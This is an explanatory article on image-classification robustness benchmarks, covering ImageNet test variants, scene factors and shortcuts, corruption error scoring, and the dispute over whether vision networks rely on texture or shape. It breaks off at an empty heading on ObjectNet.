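# Vision robustness benchmarks that vary scene properties: what drives a model's predictions beyond its accuracy

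## What an accuracy score can and cannot say about a vision model

Image classification means giving a picture one label from a fixed list. A robustness benchmark for image classifiers is a set of test images that differ from ordinary photographs, for example by having added noise, an unusual camera angle or an unfamiliar background. Researchers build these benchmarks because a model that does well on ordinary photographs can fail when the camera angle or surroundings change. They usually summarize a model's performance as a single accuracy percentage, which doesn't show which of these changes make the model fail.

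Most of this work relies on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, including strawberry, steam locomotive and 118 dog breeds. A model trains on more than a million of the photographs and is then tested on a separate validation set, which has 50,000 images according to *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022).

For each image, the model computes 1,000 raw scores called logits, one per class. The class with the highest logit is the model's answer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which that answer matches the label. Random guessing would get 0.1%, while ResNet-50, a 2016 network still used as a reference point, gets about 76%.

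Scoring each answer as right or wrong discards some information. Suppose a model shown a strawberry in good light gives a logit of 9.0 to "strawberry" and 4.0 to the runner-up, and in dim light gives them 5.1 and 5.0. The decision margin (the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit) falls from 5.0 to 0.1, but accuracy stays the same because both answers are right. Averaging thousands of such results into one score discards far more information.

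### Scene factors and shortcuts

A scene factor is a property of the scene or the camera that can vary while the object's class stays the same. Viewpoint is a scene factor because a mug is still a mug whether it is seen from the side or from directly above. Distance, background and lighting are also scene factors.

In everyday photographs these factors are entangled, meaning that they seldom vary one at a time. For example, people usually photograph skis outdoors, on snow, in bright light and from a few metres away. If a model trained on such pictures misses a pair of skis in a dim garage, nobody can tell from those pictures whether the lack of snow or the dim light caused the error.

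Entanglement gives rise to shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but fail when conditions change. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the standard example. If cows usually appear on pasture and camels on sand, a model can score well by responding to the ground, but it will then label other animals on green grass as cows. Idrissi and colleagues point to networks for detecting COVID-19 that relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease and looked accurate until they were tested in new hospitals.

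Photographers' habits also bias image datasets, an effect called capture bias. Most people photograph a chair from standing height, with the whole chair in the middle of the frame, so a model trained on these photos has seen very few chairs from below. In *MAPS*, a benchmark of rendered 3D scenes, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) count capture bias among the regularities that vision models exploit.

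An ordinary test set does little to expose any of this, because its images resemble the training images. Idrissi and colleagues had annotators mark factors such as pose and background on the whole validation set and on 12,000 training images, and found them in much the same proportions in both. A shortcut that works on the training set will therefore usually work on the test set too.

### Two models with the same score

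A hypothetical test set of 1,000 images shows how much an average can hide. It has 800 ordinary images, 100 that show the object from an unusual viewpoint and 100 that show it against an unusual background.

| Images | Number | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 760 (95%) | 760 (95%) |
| Unusual viewpoint | 100 | 20 (20%) | 70 (70%) |
| Unusual background | 100 | 70 (70%) | 20 (20%) |
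| All | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 850 (85%) |

Models A and B both have a top-1 accuracy of 85%. On images from a warehouse ceiling camera, where every viewpoint is unusual and the backgrounds are plain, model A's accuracy would drop to about 20%, while model B's would stay near 70%. The tie also depends on the mix of images in the test set. With 600 ordinary images, 300 unusual viewpoints and 100 unusual backgrounds, model A would score 70% and model B 80%.

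Real models may differ less than A and B do. Idrissi and colleagues compared 209 models and found that those with similar overall accuracy also had very similar accuracy on each factor. But Galella and colleagues, who could set each factor separately, report differences between models that overall accuracy does not capture.

Splitting the score by one factor at a time helps, but it can still mislead because factors can combine. As an example, this table divides another 1,000 invented images, all shown to a single model, into cells of 250.

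| | Usual background | Unusual background | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large object | 95% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Small object | 85% | 50% | 67.5% |
| Average | 90% | 70% | 80% |

A factor's main effect is the average change in accuracy when that factor alone is varied. Going from large to small objects lowers average accuracy from 92.5% to 67.5%, so the main effect of size is a loss of 25 points. The main effect of background is a loss of 20 points.

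An interaction is the part of a factor's effect that depends on the value of another factor. Here an unusual background lowers accuracy by 5 points when the object is large and by 35 when it is small, a difference of 30 points. If the two factors' effects added up, accuracy in the bottom-right cell would be 95 − 10 − 5 = 80%, but it is 50%. Someone who read only the main effects would wrongly expect an unusual background to lower accuracy by 20 points in both rows.

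The same table shows why entangled data are a problem. Suppose the test set held only large objects on usual backgrounds and small objects on unusual ones. Accuracy would fall from 95% to 50%, but those two figures would not be enough to work out that size alone accounts for 10 of the 45 points lost, background alone for 5, and the combination of the two for the other 30. Separating these effects also requires testing small objects on usual backgrounds and large objects on unusual ones.

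### Newer and harder test sets

Some researchers responded to doubts about the ImageNet validation set by collecting different images. Three of the resulting sets appear throughout the literature, and *Prompting without Panic* gives their sizes.

*Prompting without Panic* (2025) lists ImageNetV2 as having 10,000 images across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its makers repeated the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, to test whether models would score as well on new photographs. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images in 200 classes. Its makers downloaded labelled photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites, ran a ResNet-50 on them, and kept only those it misclassified. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images in 200 classes, all renditions such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows two typical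 examples, a king penguin as a cartoon and a cheeseburger as a toy.

All three sets are still in use. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), for instance, uses them to compare ways of training transformers. Each set normally yields a single average accuracy. A photograph may be in ImageNet-A because the animal faces away, a branch covers it or the light is poor, but a miss counts the same in every case. The cartoon penguin differs from a photographed penguin in colour, texture, outline and background all at once, so an error doesn't show which difference caused it. Idrissi and colleagues criticise ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2 for providing harder examples without revealing why models fail on them.

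### How well accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy elsewhere

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. It focused on natural distribution shift, meaning test sets of unmodified images collected differently from the training data. Every standard model did worse on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although people do about equally well on the two. But a standard model's ImageNet accuracy predicted the size of its drop almost perfectly. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other on suitably rescaled axes, the 78 standard models lay along a line, with an r² that rounds to 1.00.

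This changes what a good score on a shifted test set is worth. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the shifted set, but it started 10 points ahead and has kept only one of them. To separate robustness from plain accuracy they defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

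where acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted set, and β is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from acc₁. If standard models at 80% usually score 68% on the shifted set, a model that scores 70% there has an effective robustness of 2 points. (The name has since drifted. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* uses it for acc₂ divided by acc₁, so figures from the two works are not comparable.)

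By this measure, most techniques meant to improve robustness helped little or not at all on natural shifts. The main exception was training on much larger datasets, though it did not help consistently. On ImageNetV2, the best such models gained one or two points, while a network trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the line. Gains on ImageNet-R were far larger, up to 29 points.

Accuracy on ImageNet-A followed a different pattern because its makers selected images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance (0.5%), while for stronger models each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. The set's difficulty therefore partly reflects the errors of ResNet-50.

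Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the result to satellite images, wildlife cameras and several other sources. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, they fitted a line to the accuracies of 219 models and got an R² of 0.996. In several settings, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. One exception was Camelyon17, where models look for tumours in tissue slides and the shifted test set comes from an unseen hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one.

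A tight line on such a plot is useful for choosing a model, but it doesn't show which scene factors drive the model's predictions. Models A and B would fall on the same point if the new test set contained equal numbers of unusual viewpoints and unusual backgrounds.

### Where that finding stands now

The trend line has become less reliable since 2021, partly because of CLIP and similar models, which train on hundreds of millions of captioned images and score well above it. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022), a workshop draft, compared BASIC, a model of this type with 85.7% accuracy on ImageNet, with SEER, a model trained on images alone with 85.8%. Across natural shifts, BASIC kept about 97% of its ImageNet accuracy on average and SEER about 68%. Some of the figures come from the developers' own publications because not all the models were public, but differences in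 reporting can't easily explain such a large gap between two models with nearly the same ImageNet score.

A second criticism concerns what the correlation means. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that averaging over images produced much of the apparent evidence that shortcuts are rare in practice. Many readers had drawn that conclusion because, if models gained accuracy through shortcuts, the more accurate ones should do worse once conditions change, and they did not. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues recorded which shifted test images each of several thousand models got right, then searched for subsets of images on which higher ordinary accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy.

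They found such subsets in most of the datasets they tried, though the sizes varied widely. On wildlife photographs from a camera at a new location, the correlation was 0.89 across all images but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images (about 16%). The images outside that subset resembled the training data, with bobcats centred in the frame in daylight, while those inside it included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots. Position, occlusion and lighting are scene factors, and averaging over all the images hid their effects.

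A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the controls matter. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and checked them on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images showed almost no correlation, which rules out general difficulty as the explanation for the negative ones. But none of their datasets is ImageNet or one of its variants, and the negative subset was small for PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In the preprint, they called the positive correlation "often" an artifact of averaging. The published abstract uses "can be", which fits the evidence better.

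*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between accuracy on the original and shifted test sets negative. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* treats a strong positive correlation as a warning sign about the shifted test set. If more accurate models always do better on it, the test probably does not change the shortcut cues in a way that would hurt a model relying on them. The close correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 is therefore still a valid measurement, but it does not show that the models avoid shortcuts.

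### Qualities that accuracy does not track

Accuracy might still serve as a rough stand-in for everything else one wants from a model. The broadest check on that is by Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, who measured 326 publicly available models on nine qualities:

- top-1 accuracy on ImageNet
- adversarial robustness, the share of accuracy left after an attacker makes tiny, calculated changes to the pixels
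- corruption robustness, the share left after noise, blur, compression and the like
- out-of-domain robustness, the share left on renditions, sketches, silhouettes and similar images
- calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right
- class balance, or how evenly accuracy and confidence spread across the classes
- object focus, which they measure by the loss of accuracy when a background from another class replaces the original
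- shape bias, the share of shape choices on images whose shape and texture point to different classes
- the number of parameters, as a proxy for computing cost

Across the whole collection, most of these qualities improve together. More accurate models tend to have better out-of-domain robustness, better object focus, higher shape bias and more even accuracy across classes. Calibration is not closely related to most of the other qualities, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it improves with accuracy. One passage reports that calibration error falls as accuracy rises, but another leaves accuracy out of the list of qualities that calibration error is related to.

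Those correlations cover models ranging from weak to strong. A person choosing a model usually compares a few with nearly the same accuracy, and the robustness of such models can differ widely. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 standard models with versions trained using a long modern recipe called A1. Average accuracy was 79% for the standard versions and 80% for the A1 versions. On corrupted images, the standard versions kept 50% of their accuracy and the A1 versions kept 6%. Under adversarial attack, the figures were 12% for the standard versions and 47% for the A1 versions.

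There is a similar but smaller difference between network designs. Convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image, and transformers, which compare patches across the whole image, both reached 81% accuracy. Under corruption, transformers kept 69% of their accuracy and convolutional networks kept 62%. Hesse and colleagues advise caution with this comparison because they could not match the two groups as closely as in their other experiments.

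Vision-language models, the family that includes CLIP, were less accurate than standard models (74% against 81%), but they kept essentially all of their accuracy on out-of-domain images, while the standard models kept 56% of theirs. Some of this advantage comes from training data that include pictures much like those in the tests. That similarity does not seem to explain all of the advantage, because vision-language models also beat other models trained on similarly large datasets.

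Object focus is the only one of the nine qualities that isolates a scene factor, namely background. The survey does not measure viewpoint, distance or light direction separately, so even with a survey this wide, the owner of the warehouse camera could not determine which model to install.

### Four ways to make the test images

Benchmarks that break down a model's average accuracy differ mainly in where their images come from. The simplest ones apply noise, blur, new colours or a new texture style to the whole 2D image and leave the 3D scene unchanged. Others use photographs in which real-world factors vary together. These photographs are either newly taken, as in ObjectNet, which includes many viewpoints and backgrounds, or existing ones with added labels, as in ImageNet-X. Some benchmarks edit photographs, keeping a real object but changing its size, position or background. Others, such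 as MAPS, render scenes from a 3D model of the object, so the experimenter can set the camera, light and background separately.

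## Tests that change the whole image: noise, blur, colour and texture

The easiest way to build a robustness benchmark is to process photographs that already have labels. A program can blur or recolour every image in the ImageNet validation set without anyone taking a new picture. A researcher can then compare a model's predictions on each altered image and its original, knowing that only the processing differs. Noise, blur, colour and texture style are global image properties because a program can change them across the whole picture at once.

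### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The best-known benchmark of this type is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from 15 kinds of image corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise, which add different kinds of speckle
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
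- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severities, ranging from barely noticeable to strong enough to make the image nearly unrecognizable. This gives 75 altered versions of every validation image, or 3.75 million test images in all. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how well a model handles corruptions that were not in its training data. They supply four other corruptions for tuning models, including speckle noise and a spatter of mud or rain on the lens.

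The scoring starts with one corruption, c. A researcher measures the model's top-1 error rate (100% minus its top-1 accuracy) at each of the five severities, adds up the five rates, and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + E(2,c) + E(3,c) + E(4,c) + E(5,c)] for the model ÷ the same sum for AlexNet

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for how difficult each corruption is, since fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does.

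Suppose a model's error rates in fog are 40, 48, 56, 64 and 72%, while AlexNet's are 54, 62, 70, 78 and 86%. The sums are 280 and 350, so the model's corruption error for fog is 280 ÷ 350 = 80%.

Like accuracy on a shifted test set, mCE favours models that are accurate to begin with. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing. If the clean error is 24% for the model and 44% for AlexNet, fog adds 280 − 5 × 24 = 160 points to the model's total error over the five severities and 350 − 5 × 44 = 130 points to AlexNet's. The relative corruption error is 160 ÷ 130 = 123%, so fog increases the model's error more than AlexNet's, even though the model still makes fewer mistakes in fog.

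The original results show the same pattern.

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error on clean images fell by almost half, but the relative mCE rose slightly. Nearly all of ResNet-50's improvement in mCE came from its higher accuracy on clean images. DenseNet-121 was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but had a lower mCE.

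These figures are now out of date. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C error of 19.6 for DINOv3, a large model trained on images without labels, and 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2. Two models trained on captioned images, PEcore and SigLIP 2, had errors of 22.7 and 30.0. All four had between 87% and 90% accuracy on the ordinary validation set. SigLIP 2 was slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on that set, but its ImageNet-C error was about 50% higher. The comparison with 2019 is only rough, because the newer models were given larger versions of the images and trained on far more data.

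mCE scores are not always comparable either. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the formula to models that answer questions about images, but it averages over 49 corruption types and uses a modern model instead of AlexNet as the reference. Its scores therefore can't be compared directly with mCE scores on ImageNet-C.

The average over 15 corruptions can also hide large differences between them. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet-C is 25.7%, but its accuracy is 55.0% under changed brightness and 13.0% under Gaussian noise. TDA, a method that adjusts CLIP's predictions during testing, raises the average only to 25.8%, but it raises accuracy on pixelated images by 5.8 points and lowers accuracy under Gaussian noise by 3.4 points.

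Hendrycks and Dietterich made a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, that measures stability instead of accuracy. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames that differ very slightly, and counts how often the model's answer changes from one frame to the next. When the frames differed only in scale, ResNet-18's answer changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

### Corruptions that follow the scene's depth

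ImageNet-C's corruptions ignore depth. Its motion blur smears a nearby cup and a distant hill by the same amount, but in a real photograph taken from a moving car, the cup would smear far more. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) introduces 20 corruptions to fix this. Most of them use a depth map, which records how far each pixel's surface is from the camera.

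Fog is the easiest to follow. The colour of a pixel x in the foggy image is

I(x) = R(x) · t(x) + A · (1 − t(x)), where t(x) = exp(−β · d(x)).

R(x) is the pixel's colour in the clear photograph, A is the colour of the fog, d(x) is the distance to the surface and β sets how thick the fog is. The term t(x) is the share of the surface's light that reaches the camera. With β at 0.1 per metre, a dog 2 metres away keeps 82% of its light and remains clear, while the trees 20 metres away keep 14% and fade.

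For defocus blur, the program cuts the scene into layers by depth, picks one to keep sharp, blurs each of the others according to its distance from that layer, and puts the layers back together. For motion blur, it turns the photograph into a cloud of 3D points, moves a virtual camera a short way through the cloud, and combines the views.

ImageNet photographs don't come with depth maps, so Kar and colleagues estimated depth with the MiDaS model. To see how much the estimate matters, they corrupted 1,280 images from scanned rooms twice, once using the true depth and once using MiDaS's estimate. A vision model's errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.79. They also compared their focus effects with versions made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial program for realistic visual effects, and found a correlation of 0.80. Both checks used a model that estimates the orientation of surfaces,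 so they are only indirect evidence about image classification.

The depth-based version of ImageNet changes some comparisons between models. ANT, a training method based on noise, beats the AugMix method on ImageNet-C, but the two perform about equally on the 3D version. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix also helps much more on ImageNet-C than on the 3D version. Part of the apparent gain in robustness was therefore specific to corruptions that ignore depth. Kar and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the models rank similarly overall on both benchmarks.

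Their claim that the new corruptions overlap little with the old ones is weaker. They measured how closely a model's errors under one corruption tracked its errors under another. The average correlation was 0.32 between pairs of 2D corruptions, 0.28 between pairs of 3D ones and 0.30 between a 2D and a 3D one. By this measure, a 3D corruption differs from a 2D one about as much as two 2D corruptions differ from each other.

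A depth map also covers only what the camera captured. Kar and colleagues needed a complete 3D model of the room to change the viewpoint, hide the object behind a plant or cast a shadow from a new lamp. They could do this for scanned interiors but not for ordinary ImageNet photographs, which don't show surfaces hidden from the camera. In the scanned interiors, one segmentation model continued to find a fridge until about half of it was hidden, but got steadily worse at finding a couch as more of it was hidden.

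### Pictures whose shape and texture disagree

Noise and blur make every cue in an image harder to use. If a model fails to recognize a blurred cat, the cause could be the lost fur, the softened outline or both. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tried to separate the two by making pictures in which shape and texture point to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. This is the cue-conflict test. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network.)

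They made the pictures with style transfer. A trained network processes the cat photograph and the elephant-skin photograph. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until the network's responses to it have the same layout as its responses to the cat, which keeps ears and legs in place, and the same overall statistics as its responses to the elephant skin. These statistics describe which visual patterns occur together anywhere in the image.

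Geirhos and colleagues started from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, in 16 everyday classes such as bear, bottle and truck. They kept only the images that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They generated 1,280 cue-conflict images from these and showed them to the networks and to human participants. Each participant saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

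Shape bias is calculated only from the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

If a model's prediction matches the shape in 20 of 100 images, the texture in 60 and neither in 20, its shape bias is 20 ÷ (20 + 60) = 25%, because the calculation leaves out the images where it matches neither.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks usually classified the cat with elephant skin as an elephant, and their shape bias was far lower, at 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

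One possible explanation is that texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with BagNets, networks that can't combine information from distant parts of an image. A BagNet restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet images. They then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which left shapes mostly intact but made texture useless for identifying the class. When trained and tested on this dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, the same kind of BagNet reached only 10.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

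Training on Stylized-ImageNet also raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, so a strong preference for texture is not a fixed property of this type of network. However, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both datasets and then briefly on ImageNet alone restored accuracy to 76.7%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adding the stylized images to the training data also made ResNet-50 more robust to corruptions, lowering its mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. The shape bias may not be the cause. Repainting an image also changes its colours and fine detail, and a model that has learned from such varied images may cope better with damage for that reason alone. In Geirhos and colleagues' own tests, the stylized network did better under almost every distortion except blur. The blur result counts against the shape explanation, because a moderate blur removes fine texture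 and leaves the outline visible.

### How training changes shape bias

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) asked whether training data more natural than painted photographs would have a similar effect.

They first checked whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shape and texture cues, using the shape as the label in some runs and the texture in others. The cleanest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, because there the two tasks are equally difficult in principle. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. AlexNet also needed less data and less time to learn the large letter.

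Hermann and colleagues next tested random cropping, a standard training step that cuts a random piece out of each photograph and enlarges it. The piece can be as small as 8% of the picture. A crop that small from a photograph of a dog may contain only fur, so the network learns to identify the dog by its fur. When they used a fixed central crop instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then returned to random crops and added other changes to the training images one after another.

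| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 44.4% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Also with crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Also with stronger changes and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

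The same network thus went from a clear texture bias to a clear shape bias without training on any paintings. Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 30.5% on human-drawn sketches but fell by more than 5 points on ordinary photographs, which suggests that texture is a useful cue on ImageNet and that using it less lowers a model's accuracy there. Hermann and colleagues conclude that people and networks may differ here mainly because people see objects in all kinds of light, while most photographs in the large datasets show well-lit scenes.

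The "neither" column, which follows from their other figures, points to a weakness of the test. In every row, around 40% of the answers matched neither the shape nor the texture, and the shape bias measure excludes all of them. Geirhos and colleagues had noted that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognize.

### The dispute over the cue-conflict test

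Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the standard claim that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. Their main objection is that a network's predictions can follow texture when it conflicts with shape, even if the network doesn't depend on texture in normal use.

They also found three faults in the test's design. The "texture" that style transfer adds includes colour and pieces of outline, so a model that answers "chair" may have recognized part of a chair. Style transfer also spreads the texture over both the object and the background, so the texture covers more area than the shape. The icons that the human participants clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased people towards shape.

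Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 classes. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into tiles and shuffling them, using a 3 by 3 grid to break up the overall outline and a 6 by 6 grid to break up the parts as well. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces and is designed to keep edges sharp, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written class names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

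| | Outline broken up (3 × 3) | Parts broken up (6 × 6) | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ViT (a transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed away and 72% when the parts were broken up, which suggests that it did not depend mainly on texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mostly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this dependence. Better training is not always enough, because EfficientNet, a more recent convolutional network, kept only 24% of its accuracy on the 6 by 6 grid.

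The result also depends on the kind of image. When the same architecture was trained on medical images, its response to removing colour differed most from that of models trained on everyday objects. Smoothing the texture hurt performance much more on satellite and aerial images than on other kinds, which makes sense for classes such as fields and housing.

The columns of that table are hard to compare because shuffling 36 tiles may do more damage than smoothing, in which case the larger loss is weak evidence about the model. Burgert and colleagues' measurements support this. On a scale where the original image scores 1, a typical bilateral filter left a texture score of 0.52, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left a shape score of 0.18. The researchers acknowledge that texture remains after filtering and that the tile edges may themselves disturb a model.

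Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, build their reply on this mismatch. They set out to compare alterations that destroy equal amounts of information about the class. To measure that amount, they describe each image with a fixed set of hand-designed features that record patterns at several scales, and calculate

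J = scatter between classes ÷ scatter within classes.

J is high when images of the same class lie close together and different classes lie far apart. Their Semantic Degradation Index is then

SDI = 1 − J(altered images) ÷ J(original images).

If blurring lowers J from 2.0 to 1.2, the SDI is 0.4. Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to suppress texture and grid distortion, which bends the image, to suppress shape, applying each at many strengths. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

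Jiang and colleagues' experiment doesn't overturn Burgert and colleagues' result, although matching the strength of the alterations is the right idea. Jiang and colleagues replaced the tile shuffle with a smooth distortion, which bends an ear or a wheel but leaves it largely whole. The experiment therefore tests overall shape much more than the local shape that Burgert and colleagues had found to matter. Blur also harms shape. In a typical setting, it reduced one of the two shape measurements to 0.57 of its original value. And two alterations that damage hand-designed features equally may not equally damage the features a network uses. Testing how well people recognize the two sets of images would help to settle whether they are equally hard.

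Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the separate shape and texture cues in the cue-conflict images. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means everyone gave the same answers and 0 means agreement was no better than chance. If people often disagree about what the texture is, a model that fails to name it isn't necessarily ignoring texture.

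They also object to the shape-bias ratio. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets a shape bias of 80%, the same as a model that names them in 80% and 20%, although the first gives either answer in only 10% of images. When Kim and colleagues stored a ResNet's internal numbers with less and less precision, its ImageNet accuracy fell while its shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose, so someone reading only the shape bias would think that the damaged network had become more like a person.

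The replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten classes, such as clock, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry, have a distinctive texture. Each image presents only one cue. An image scores 1 if the model ranks the right class first among all 1,000 classes, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and 1/100 if it ranks it hundredth. The average scores measure sensitivity to shape and to texture separately, so a model can do well or badly on both. Agreement among people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

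On these images, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined sensitivity, almost an even split, whereas the old images had given a texture preference of 0.77. Kim and colleagues take this as support for Burgert and colleagues' view of ResNet-50, though they criticize that study for not fully accounting for low-level texture. However, shape and texture now come from different classes, so the split partly reflects how easy clocks are to recognize compared with strawberries. The new design also no longer shows which cue the model follows when both are present.

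Geirhos and colleagues' narrower finding still holds. When style transfer puts the texture of one class on the shape of another, networks with standard ImageNet training choose the texture far more often than people do. The broader claim, that these networks recognize ordinary photographs mainly by texture, is unproven because the answer depends on how each cue is suppressed. The evidence that training matters is stronger than the evidence for either side of the dispute, since Hermann and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues each obtained very different results from the same ResNet-50 architecture by changing how they trained it.

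### What these tests can say about a scene

Whole-image tests can establish cause and effect in a way that a fresh set of photographs can't, because each altered image can be compared with its original. If a model recognizes 760 of 1,000 photographs in colour and 700 of the same photographs in greyscale, the conversion caused the loss of 60, since the viewpoint, distance and background objects were identical both times. The cause is harder to identify when an alteration changes several properties at once. Greyscale conversion removes little besides colour, but blur weakens both texture and edges, so a loss under blur could be due to either or both.

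The same feature stops these tests from measuring the effect of viewpoint, distance or lighting, since they never vary them. Some corruptions look like substitutes, but they reproduce only part of what happens in a real scene:

- Brightness in ImageNet-C changes the picture as a whole. Moving a lamp from the ceiling to the floor would change which surfaces are lit, reverse the shading on a face and throw shadows in new directions.
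- Blur removes fine detail, as distance does. But a distant mug also takes up less of the picture, and more of its surroundings come into view.
- ImageNet-P includes a "tilt" that imitates a small change of viewpoint by turning the flat image, like a print held at an angle. It can't reveal a side of the object that the camera didn't see.

Even simulated camera faults only approximate real ones, so some researchers instead photograph the same scene with different camera settings. In texture tests, style transfer repaints both the object and its background, so the results can't show which change affected the model's answer. Separating the two effects requires replacing the background alone or changing the surface of a rendered 3D object.

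A model with a low mCE may therefore still fail on a chair photographed from below. ImageNet-C includes such a view only if a photographer happened to take one, and all 75 corrupted versions of that photo keep the same angle. Testing whether the angle caused the failure requires a second picture of the same chair from another position.

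## Photographs taken to break the usual combinations of object, angle and background

To test a model on an overturned chair, a researcher can ask someone to tip a chair over and photograph it. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues did this on a large scale for *ObjectNet* (2019). They paid people to photograph objects at home, and chose the room, camera angle and object position at random so that objects would no longer appear mainly in their usual settings.

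### How ObjectNet works

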